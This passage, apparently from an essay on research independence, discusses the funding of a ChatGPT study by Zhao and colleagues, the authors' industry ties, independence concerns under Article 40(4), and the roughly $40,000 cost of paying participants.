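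Zhao and colleagues were more independent of the company whose product they studied. They chose ChatGPT before OpenAI gave them a grant to pay participants, and they also had funding from Stanford and the US National Science Foundation. They report that OpenAI had no part in the research or the decision to publish. One author works for Google DeepMind, and another had internships at Microsoft and Apple in 2026, but the team says none of these companies was involved either. The code and data are available, so other researchers can check the analysis.

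A company's grants can still influence research even if it never interferes in a particular study, because the company decides which proposals to fund and researchers may hope for another grant. Such funding would also be a problem under Article 40(4), where the regulator would have to decide whether a team funded by OpenAI was independent of commercial interests.

For a trial of this size, researchers could avoid the problem cheaply. If everyone had complied and completed every survey, the participants would have earned:

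*306 × $80 + 319 × $5.71 + 625 × $22.25 ≈ $40,000*

A university or public funder could cover that cost. But the team could not buy complete usage data, which Meta had for its own trials.
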